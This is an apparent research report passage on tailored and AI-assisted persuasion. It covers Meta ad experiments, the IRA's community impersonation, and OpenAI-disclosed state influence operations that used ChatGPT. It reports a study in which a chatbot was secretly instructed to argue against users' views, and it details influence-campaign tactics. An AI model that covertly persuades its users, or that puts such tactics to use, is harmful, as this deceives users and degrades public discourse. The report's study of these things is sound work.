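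The researchers tailored the text in three ways. Linguistic personalisation changed the tone and form of address, for example by using informal, energetic language for young adults. Conceptual personalisation added a theme that the article did not contain, such as nostalgia for older readers. Contextual personalisation highlighted details already in the article that were likely to interest the group, such as the physical challenge of a hike for men. Linguistic personalisation most resembles community tailoring, since it fits a message to how a group is assumed to talk.

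Each group saw five versions of the advertisement, with each person seeing only one. The table shows the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on it.

| Group | Image only | Generic text | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 or over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

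El Fraihi and colleagues found no significant overall gain from any of the strategies. A rough pooling of their figures gives 22.0% for the personalised advertisements and 20.6% for the generic ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it is also compatible with a real gain of up to about 3 points. On average, the image alone did as well as the image with a generic paragraph, so changing the paragraph's wording was unlikely to make much difference. The experiment was therefore not a sensitive test of tailoring.

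Matching the tone had the most uneven results. Compared with generic text, tone-matched text did 6 points better among women and young adults, 2 points worse among men and 5 points worse among older adults. The loss among older adults was the only statistically significant subgroup effect. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, but they fit the survey evidence that a model can misjudge a group, so that tailored text does worse than generic text.

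Members of a group can also misjudge each other. El Fraihi and colleagues showed the same advertisements to 200 people from each group in a survey. Men, women and young adults most often preferred the generic text. Older adults most often preferred the conceptual version themselves, but when asked which version would appeal most to people like them, they most often chose the linguistic one (37.5%), which older adults on Meta ignored. An operator who hired an older person to advise on tone might have received the same bad advice.

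These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the text. Meta's testing tool splits the audience among the versions, but the delivery system still chooses who sees the advertisement within each group, so Eckles and colleagues' objection to the Facebook personality experiments applies here too. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat their results as estimates of how the text affected an individual.

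In another experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues ran the tailored advertisements with no target audience, so that Meta's delivery software alone determined which adults in the United Kingdom saw them. When the advertisement had only an image, 62.7% of the people reached were men. Adding text in a tone meant for women reduced that to 54.4%. Adding contextual text for young adults raised their share of the audience from 41% to 49%.

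Tailoring the text to older adults had the opposite of the intended effect. They made up 14% of the audience for the image alone, but only 8% when the text used a tone or themes meant for them. The platform's delivery system apparently predicted that older people would not be interested in the article, and text that addressed them directly did not change that prediction. Tailored text can therefore affect who receives a message as well as how they respond, but an operator who doesn't control the delivery system can't rely on the result.

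Personalised text was also slightly cheaper for most groups. The best personalised version for each group cost between 7% and 23% less per interaction than the generic one. These figures overstate the benefit, because an advertiser would not know in advance which of the three versions would do best, and in some groups a personalised version cost more than the generic one.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

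Meta's users could react to an advertisement without changing their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured opinions directly and followed people for much longer. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

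For 1,422 participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. It was supposed to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. A control group of 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a typical survey experiment.

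| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
| Feeling that the chatbot was biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The effect of the hidden persuasion was only just significant under a preregistered one-sided test, and the 1-point change in support could easily be due to chance.

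Many people never received the message. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of this group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen it for its relevance to jobs, money and AI. Conversations about abortion made up 0.04% of the total.

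The message also had little effect on the people who received it. Some mentions were too hedged to count as an argument for the assigned side, so the researchers estimated the effect on people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot did argue for that side. The hidden instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by that increase gives 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passages that named basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded.

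Forgetting may partly explain why the effect was weak. Among people who gave the chatbot an opening to make its argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who heard it was 0.14 SD. The researchers warn that this subgroup was not randomly chosen. In an earlier trial on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to defend social media. Attitudes initially shifted by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was too small to detect by nine weeks.

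Even the restrained version made people see the chatbot as slightly more biased. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD on each measure. Their trust in it and how much they used it did not change detectably. A company that controlled a popular chatbot could make it argue more forcefully, but the company would then be easier to catch.

This experiment tested delivery, not norm tailoring. The chatbot adjusted its side of the argument to the person's prior view, but the researchers did not compare a version that knew a community's norms with one that did not. The setting also differs from most influence operations because the persuader ran the platform and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and an outsider posting in a forum cannot count on either advantage. But a forum post can be as long as its author likes and stay on the subject, so it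 need not be as weak as a passing remark.

### Reach multiplied by effect

The average effect on an audience is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on those reached. In the chatbot experiment, the effect fell roughly tenfold, from 0.36 to 0.034 SD. Reaching only about half the group accounts for a factor of two, and the weakness of the message for the remaining factor of five.

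The same multiplication shows how much a small gain from tailoring matters. In the largest survey experiment, conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points, and personal information added 0.43. Political campaigns that used chatbots to text with voters before the 2026 US midterm elections, described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, offer a more realistic picture of reach. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that, by one campaign's own account, only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. The table combines these figures, on the generous assumption that everyone reached would be as attentive as a paid participant.

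| Share of audience reached | Average effect without personal information (pp) | Added by personal information (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in a survey | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| 51%, as in the chatbot experiment | 4.3 | 0.22 |
| 1.7%, as in the text campaign | 0.14 | 0.007 |

A reach of 1.7% in an audience of a million is 17,000 people. Personalising the conversation for all of them would have the same added effect as getting another 860 people to reply to the generic version. An operator with limited time would probably do better to look for those 860 people.

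Tailoring would not greatly reduce the cost either. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. If free personalisation made each conversation 5% more effective, the cost would fall to about $46 to $70. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, because it is hard to expose large numbers of people to them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise considers it harder to get people's attention than to persuade them.

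This calculation leaves out any readers a post might gain because knowledge of the community's norms kept it from being ignored or deleted. A 5% gain in persuasiveness persuades no more people than a 5% gain in readers, and a post that stays up for a day on a busy forum could easily have several times the readers of one that moderators remove within the hour. The Zurich researchers did not report how many people read each comment or how many comments moderators removed. At their success rates, a community-aligned comment would have to reach almost twice as many posters as a generic one to win the same number of deltas.

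## Campaigns run by people before generative AI

Between 2014 and 2017, employees of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, Russia, studied American communities and posed as their members online. They did by hand much of what an operator might now use a norm model to do. Their pages attracted millions of followers and helped bring some Americans to street demonstrations, but the main studies of opinions and votes found no clear effect.

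The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019, and the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *Indictment* (2018) both describe the operation in detail. The indictment consists of allegations. The committee drew on it, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but the committee also used interviews that former employees gave to journalists and data from the social media companies.

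### Posing as members of a community

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Russian president, funded the Internet Research Agency (IRA). By April 2014 the IRA had a department targeting the United States, and by July 2016 the department had more than 80 employees. They ran Facebook pages and Instagram accounts that each seemed to belong to one American community.

| Page or account | Supposed community | Platform | Followers |
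|---|---|---|---|
| United Muslims of America | Muslims | Facebook | over 325,000 |
| @Blackstagram_ | Black Americans | Instagram | over 300,000 |
| Heart of Texas | Texans, including supporters of secession | Facebook | over 250,000 |
| Army of Jesus | Conservative Christians | Facebook | over 216,000 |
| @american.veterans | Veterans and patriotic conservatives | Instagram | about 216,000 |

The IRA put the most effort into targeting Black Americans. New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, which analyzed the companies' data for the committee, counted dozens of pages and accounts aimed at them, and one or two for each of the other ethnic and religious groups.

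Most posts were harmless filler that made the fake members believable. Only about 7% of the IRA's Facebook posts mentioned Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump by name. In late October 2016, the IRA's Army of Jesus page posted devotional messages such as "Rise and shine-realize His blessing!" On 1 November it claimed that Clinton had approved the removal of God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to devotional messages.

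The IRA tailored its posts to communities, since everyone who followed a page saw the same posts. It made little use of microtargeting. It spent about $100,000 on advertisements over two years and aimed them at broad places and interests. It never used the Facebook tool that lets an advertiser upload a list of particular people, and about a quarter of its advertisements were never shown to anyone.

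### How the staff learned American norms

The IRA's staff began by tracking American groups on social media, recording each group's size, how often it posted and how many comments it received. In June 2014 two employees, who had hidden their employer's name to get visas, toured nine states. The IRA received a report on what they had learned.

Much of the work was reading. One former employee said staff had to study tens of thousands of comments to learn the language and habits of American internet users. Managers taught them to avoid crude language that would put readers off. They also banned the American department from promoting Russia or its president, because they thought Americans didn't normally talk about Russia. A leaked guide to WorldNetDaily, a fringe news site, explained the community's norms and taboos to outsiders, warning that the site would not publish insults to Americans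 as a people or vulgar attacks on Barack Obama.

The IRA also learned from results by counting the likes, comments and reposts its own content received, much as ValueScope learns a forum's preferences from votes. Managers reviewed posts to check that they looked American and told the writers how to improve them.

The IRA got some of its knowledge from Americans who didn't know whom they were helping. In 2016 an activist in Texas advised an IRA employee to concentrate on "purple states" such as Colorado, Virginia and Florida, which can vote for either party. *The Russia Investigations*, from the Illinois public radio station WILL, notes that this might seem obvious to Americans. An ordinary chatbot could now give the same advice, and probably most of the other advice too.

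The staff's knowledge was imperfect but sufficient. In August 2016 they emailed grassroots groups in Florida on behalf of "a conservative patriot community named as Being Patriotic", and wrote that purple states would "predestine" the winner. According to the indictment, many of the Trump-supporting groups they contacted still agreed to take part in their rallies. People may not look closely at the grammar of a message that appears to come from an ally.

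Facebook found the pages by way of the IRA's advertisements, not because of a cultural mistake. It discovered the advertisements in 2017 and then traced the unpaid posts to the same accounts. The IRA had bought almost all of the advertisements in rubles, which better knowledge of Texans or evangelical Christians would not have hidden.

### Engagement

The committee's figures for engagements, which are likes, shares, comments and similar reactions, are large. The last column is a simple division.

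| Platform | Posts | Engagements | Engagements per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 116,000 | 187 million | about 1,600 |
| Facebook | 61,500 | 76.5 million | about 1,240 |
| Twitter | 8.5 million | 72 million | about 8 |

The Twitter figures cover other audiences too, since more than half of the tweets were in Russian. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans came into contact with the IRA's posts between 2015 and 2017. American Facebook users produced nearly 9 billion interactions about the 2016 election alone, and the IRA's total interactions on all subjects were less than 1% of that.

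Researchers can't tell from these numbers how much the tailoring contributed, because the IRA ran no equally polished generic pages for comparison. The numbers are also a poor measure of users' opinions. Someone who liked a devotional post on Army of Jesus was probably expressing a faith they already had, and the like isn't evidence of their view of Clinton.

Resembling a community's real pages likely helped IRA pages reach more of its members for free. Facebook told the committee that its software sometimes recommended IRA pages to people who followed similar pages, although nobody measured how many followers the IRA gained this way.

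### Protests and local organisers

The IRA's effect on behaviour is easiest to see in the events it promoted. Facebook identified at least 130 of them, and about 62,500 users said they would attend one. In May 2016 Heart of Texas called a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and United Muslims of America called a rally in support of the centre for the same time and place. The IRA spent $200 promoting the two events. Both drew crowds, and the confrontation escalated into verbal attacks.

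The IRA needed local people for much of this. It paid one activist about $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes to Black Americans in a park, and paid others to build a cage on a lorry and play Clinton as a prisoner. The Russian news outlet RBC estimated that the IRA spent about $80,000 supporting 100 American activists, who organised about 40 protests.

Some of these people did things they would not otherwise have done, at least not on that day. The IRA is less likely to have given them new opinions. The committee quotes Alexander Sharavin, who heads a military research institute in Moscow, as saying that a campaign against the British queen would fail because people had no existing quarrel with her to exploit. In Houston people were already divided, so the IRA needed to know only what the dispute was about and where to stage it.

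### Studies of opinions and votes

In 2020, Christopher Bail and colleagues published one of the first tests of the IRA's effect on opinions. They followed American Twitter users in late 2017 and checked whether those who interacted with IRA accounts changed more than others did. They found no substantial effect on six political attitudes and behaviours. But the data covered a single month, a year after the election, and Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. The users who interacted with the IRA were also strongly partisan to begin with, which left less room for change.

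*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is a later study that covers the election itself. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote. They also collected every post from the accounts those users followed, about 1.2 billion in all, and searched for posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to the IRA.

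The most exposed 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures to IRA posts, and the most exposed 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

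Eady and colleagues then compared each person's exposure with changes in their views on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, and their vote. They found no meaningful relationship with any of these. The estimates for political views were around 0.05 standard deviations, and for 17 of 18 outcomes the researchers could rule out anything above 0.2. The estimated change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from −1.15 to 0.78.

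A limit of 0.2 SD rules out a large effect, but not one as small as the one Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The Twitter study was observational, so people with more IRA posts in their feeds may have differed from others in ways that masked an effect. The researchers also knew only which posts could have appeared in a feed, not which ones people read.

In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) offer some evidence that Russian trolling affected American politics. They reasoned that Russian public holidays are unrelated to American politics, so any change in the United States on those days might be due to the trolls taking time off. The troll accounts posted 35% fewer tweets on holidays, and betting markets gave the Democrats better odds on those days.

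This is clever but weak evidence of changed votes. Betting odds reflect what gamblers expect, and it is hard to see why a day with fewer tweets would change voters' minds and the next day change them back. Only about 14 such holidays fell between the opening of the markets in November 2014 and the election. One of them, 8 March 2016, was the day of the Michigan primaries, which could have moved the odds regardless of Russian activity.

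### Effects a national survey would miss

The study by Eady and colleagues is a weak test of whether tailoring posts to a community works. It covers only Twitter, where people saw most IRA posts because an account they followed had retweeted them. On Facebook and Instagram, millions of people chose to follow IRA pages that claimed to share their identity. The IRA also concentrated its efforts to reach Black Americans on those pages. A representative sample of 1,496 adults would include only about 180 Black Americans, so even a large effect on Black activists in a few cities could have disappeared in the average.

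A survey of this size would probably also include nobody who protested outside the Islamic centre in Houston, let alone the local people who helped to organise the protests. If the IRA turned a mildly interested person into an organiser, or made two neighbouring groups afraid of each other, the effect could have lasted for years without changing a national estimate. To measure it, researchers would have had to interview those people before and after the campaign, which is impossible when nobody knows that the campaign exists.

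The record also leaves out undetected campaigns. Studies rely on accounts that the platforms identified, and the committee acknowledged that the full extent of the Russian activity was unknown. If cultural knowledge helps operators avoid exposure, the campaigns that used it most successfully will be missing from the data.

Eady and colleagues also raise the possibility that the campaign's largest effect came from convincing Americans that it had worked. News of the interference may have damaged trust in elections more than the posts did. An operator could get that result even if its posts persuaded no one, and perhaps even because it was caught.

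### Moral language and tone

Feehan (2026) found in *Framing Influence* that Russian tweets containing moral language received more engagement than other Russian tweets, even after accounting for partisan words and emotion. The relationship was strongest for language about authority and care. An operator would have little need for a norm model to choose care, since it was the top value of most people in Reinero and colleagues' experiments.

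Moral tweets may also have been about more exciting subjects, which would explain some of the engagement. Attracting attention is different from persuading, and moral appeals made Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots less persuasive.

Feehan also trained software to sort American tweets into those written by politicians, politically engaged users and random users. It classified 49% of the Russian tweets as written by engaged users, 46% by random users and only 5% by politicians. This suggests that the staff had learned to sound like ordinary people. But the software had only American categories to choose from, so it could not have labelled a tweet as foreign, however odd it sounded.

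Other governments' campaigns sounded quite different. In *The Language of Influence*, Shafin and Ahmed (2025) used software to rate the tone of two million tweets from Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations.

| Twitter release | Negative | Angry | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2019 | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| Iran, 2018 | 20% | 26% | 7% |
| Iran, 2019 | 29% | 40% | 8% |
| Russia, 2019 | 41% | 57% | 18% |

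According to Shafin and Ahmed, the contrast arose because the Russian accounts tried to divide people, while the Chinese ones promoted a good image of China. That is plausible, but the software had to label every tweet as anger, joy, optimism or sadness, which probably exaggerates the emotion in neutral posts. Twitter also did not specifically attribute this batch of Russian accounts to the IRA. The comparison describes how the operators wrote but does not measure how well they matched a community's norms or whether anyone believed them.

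### Cambridge Analytica

The IRA hardly used personal data, but Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made it the selling point. The company worked for Trump's 2016 campaign and claimed that it could target voters by psychological profile. It had acquired data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, collected through a personality quiz, and it advertised that it held more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, told Parliament in October 2020 that this claim appeared to be exaggerated. She found that the company mostly used well-known methods and widely available software, and that some of its own staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions. The company's fame is not evidence that psychological targeting works, because Denham's inquiry concerned the misuse of data and did not test whether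 the advertisements changed votes.

### The human baseline

A norm model has to improve on what the IRA's staff achieved. They passed as Americans for more than two years, built large audiences and recruited local helpers, all with fairly basic cultural knowledge. Any effect they had on opinions was too small for the available studies to detect, so a model that only matched their knowledge would give an operator no proven power to persuade.

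A tool that only predicts community norms could save money, but perhaps not much. The IRA's English-language writers earned up to about $1,000 a month in 2015. At that rate, 80 employees would cost up to about $80,000 a month, and learning norms was only part of their job, which also included writing posts, answering messages and arranging rallies. Operators now give some of that work to language models, which could save far more than predicting norms alone.

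Americans were also easy for the IRA to study, because they argue in public, in a language that many Russians can read, and write more than any newcomer could finish reading. A closed group that speaks a minority language would have been much harder for the IRA's staff to imitate, so the IRA's record doesn't show how well people could imitate such a group without a norm model.

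## Campaigns that used language models, 2023 to 2026

Operators now use language models for much of the writing and translation that the Internet Research Agency's staff did by hand. OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In the 2026 cases, most social media posts drew few readers, and the operations that spread furthest got their stories into real news outlets. Nobody has measured whether any of the operations changed opinions. The operators mostly used general chatbots, and OpenAI's 2026 reports mention no model built to predict a community's norms. The cases therefore show what an ordinary chatbot adds to a campaign, and a norm model would have to improve on that.

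### The Breakout Scale

The Breakout Scale rates an influence operation from 1 to 6 by how far it spread beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published it in 2020 through the Brookings Institution.

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no sign of spread beyond one community |
| 2 | Several platforms with little sign that real people picked it up, or several communities on one platform |
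| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other public figures |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or some other concrete action |

An operation's category depends on the furthest point it reached, not on the size of its audience. A network with more than a million subscribers can stay in Category 3, below an operation that reached Category 4 through one article on a regional news site. The scale doesn't measure persuasion either. If a politician responds angrily to a fake story, the operation's rating rises whether or not any voter believes the story.

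In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five operations that had used its models, and none rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). By October 2026, OpenAI had rated one operation Category 5. The higher rating is weak evidence that language models made propaganda more convincing, because that operation used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork.

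| Campaign, with the month of OpenAI's 2026 report | Main use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Japan's prime minister, from China (February) | Editing status reports | None given |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina (February) | Articles and comments | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa (February) | Articles and posts | Low 4 |
| Rybar, a pro-Russian network (February) | Posts, comments and translation | High 3 |
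| US data centres and tariffs, from China (June) | Comments and images | 1 |
| Fake institute in Israel, from Russia (August) | Posts promoting its website | Low 3 |
| Fake research centre in Latin America, from Russia (October) | Internal reports | 5 |
| Fake journalists, from Iran (October) | Polishing articles and pitches | 4 |

### Posing as Americans and as Chinese immigrants

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of one group seem to have worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills.

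They had picked a real grievance and linked to genuine news stories about it. Their hashtags were less convincing. Someone angry about a household bill would probably not use #capacityauction, which is electricity industry jargon, or #datacentersuccess, which reads like praise for what the campaign was attacking.

The same operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. Chinese operators presumably need less help to pass as Chinese immigrants than as other Americans, and the plan would have used a real person's credibility. OpenAI did not report whether the officer responded.

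The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for short, colloquial comments and for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not China or its leader. The Internet Research Agency had a similar rule against promoting Russia to Americans. OpenAI put the tariffs campaign in Category 1. It gave the data centre campaign no separate rating, but found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity.

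OpenAI has its own interests here, since it depends on data centres and some accounts linked to the tariffs campaign falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. These operations alone do not show that opposition to data centres is foreign. OpenAI itself says the operators were exploiting concerns that the public already had.

### The hashtag against Japan's prime minister

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The user's plan drew on complaints that Japanese people might have about immigration, the cost of living and American tariffs.

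ChatGPT refused to help with the plan. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report listed hashtags, including an awkward Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". In November, accounts began posting a more idiomatic hashtag with the same meaning. OpenAI thinks the same operators had probably revised the original.

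One YouTube channel posted the same video under both versions of the hashtag, a crude test of whether more idiomatic language attracted more viewers. By 28 November, none of the copies had more than four views. The idiomatic hashtag could hardly have helped, because almost nobody saw the videos. Posts on X typically got no reactions, and the most viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

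The campaign also tried to use a taboo. One account on X said that Takaichi had threatened war with China over Taiwan, and that even Japan's far-right prime ministers had respected the taboo against doing so. A norm model might have suggested the same attack, but it would not have given the campaign an audience.

The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations" and described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments.

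Harassment of Chinese dissidents may have done more damage. The user claimed that some had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify most of this, but it found that X had restricted one target's account. The operators spread false reports of a dissident's death and linked others to a sex scandal. Such attacks depend on knowing what would hurt or disgrace a particular person, and they can silence someone without persuading any readers.

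### Views and follower counts

Rybar is a pro-Russian network whose main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI found that a user had asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and that six of them later appeared on different X accounts.

| | Most viewed tweet | Least viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | over 150,000 | 57 |
| Account's followers | over 600,000 | 827 |

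OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. The same model wrote the tweets from the same instructions, so the comparison is better than most in these reports. But the tweets differed in wording, and nobody randomly assigned them to accounts.

Follower counts also don't fully explain view counts. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views. In an operation aimed at Africa, a single TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers had videos with anywhere from 87 to 63,300 views (OpenAI, 2025). The difference must have come from the videos themselves or from how TikTok recommended them. Knowing what a community likes might make a popular video more likely, though one popular video among 56 could also be luck.

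Rybar's sales plans included offline work as well as posts. A user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, which would recruit local agents and organise large events. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that any of the offline work took place.

### Articles in local news

Two of the campaigns in OpenAI's February report failed on social media but got articles into real news outlets. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentine authorities had arrested. Its operators worked from several countries, including Pakistan, where one had links to a business that runs campaigns for hire. They used ChatGPT to translate articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish and then write comments about them.

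Their Facebook pages, which posed as Argentine news outlets, typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts got fewer than ten reactions. Some accounts commented on *Rolling Stone* magazine's posts about music to complain about its reporting on Rudnev. One person replied, "eh????" ChatGPT could supply the local dialect, but its users still broke the norm that comments should be about the post, which people can learn without a norm model.

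The other campaign praised Russia and criticised Western countries in articles for African readers. Many were credited to Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name and no credible evidence that he exists. Some of the articles covered local disputes, such as court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya, so the operators evidently followed African news. One of their Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none.

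OpenAI placed both campaigns at the low end of Category 4 because news sites had published their articles. It could not establish why the Argentine outlets accepted them. In an earlier case, OpenAI thought an operator might have got articles onto Latin American news sites at least partly by paying for them. A paid article has to satisfy only the people who sell the space. Even an unpaid article has to get past only a few editors, whose preferences are visible in what they publish. An operator can learn a news site's norms by reading it or by pasting recent articles into a chatbot.

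### The fake institute

Some operators have created organisations to make their views look respectable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the institute also claimed at least three of the think tank's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

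The operators used ChatGPT to promote the website and told it to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. They were less careful with other text. One article on the website, not written by ChatGPT, called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. A Telegram channel posing as American promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". An ordinary chatbot would probably have caught both mistakes.

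These slips helped OpenAI trace the work to Russian speakers, but its investigation began with the posts the operators had written in ChatGPT. Using a chatbot to sound more native therefore brought a new risk of exposure, at least for operators who used a model that its maker could monitor. The posts drew few views, though the associated Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

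### A school event in Peru and invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes the operation that OpenAI put in Category 5. The Russian operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and to have told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a nationalist leader, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews.

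A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news report on it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who say they support Bandera from entering the country. The politician's response is the reason for the rating.

This is the clearest real example of an operator exploiting a taboo. A school event that would have drawn little notice in Lima was an outrage in Poland, and the operators seem to have understood the difference. But Polish feelings about Bandera are common knowledge in the region, so a norm model would have added nothing. The politician may well have already held the same view. The evidence is also incomplete, because the link between the fake message and the event rests partly on the operators' own reports,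 and OpenAI warns that they took credit for other events they had nothing to do with.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write those reports for their superiors. They also used it to make some fake documents and scripts for audio recordings. A few of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

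Even this operation relied on local people. It ran a fake research centre that recruited Latin Americans to interview experts and write studies, apparently without telling the recruits about the Russian connection. They seem to have written much of what the centre published themselves. The operators hired locals even though capable chatbots were available, perhaps because a chatbot can't meet an expert or vouch for an institution in person.

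The same report describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles under the journalists' names, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which got little response. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

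Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write articles that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. This is the best evidence of uplift in the 2026 reports, although it is an expert's judgement rather than a measured comparison. Getting published also did not always require convincing an editor. One of the invented journalists posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that anyone can join and that staff do not review before publication.

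OpenAI says operations that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition on the Breakout Scale, where any mainstream coverage puts an operation in category 4. But the Iranian case supports the claim independently of the scale, since the same operators wrote both articles and comments and apparently got much more exposure from the articles.

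### The 2026 US midterms

Russia, China and Iran all tried to influence Americans before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Russia was the most aggressive, according to people familiar with US intelligence who were interviewed for *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). Officials worried that foreign operators would use chatbots to plan campaigns against the elections, but it was unclear whether they were doing so. Senator Mark Warner warned that such tools could help operators find audiences and make their work more effective, but he offered no measurements of their effect.

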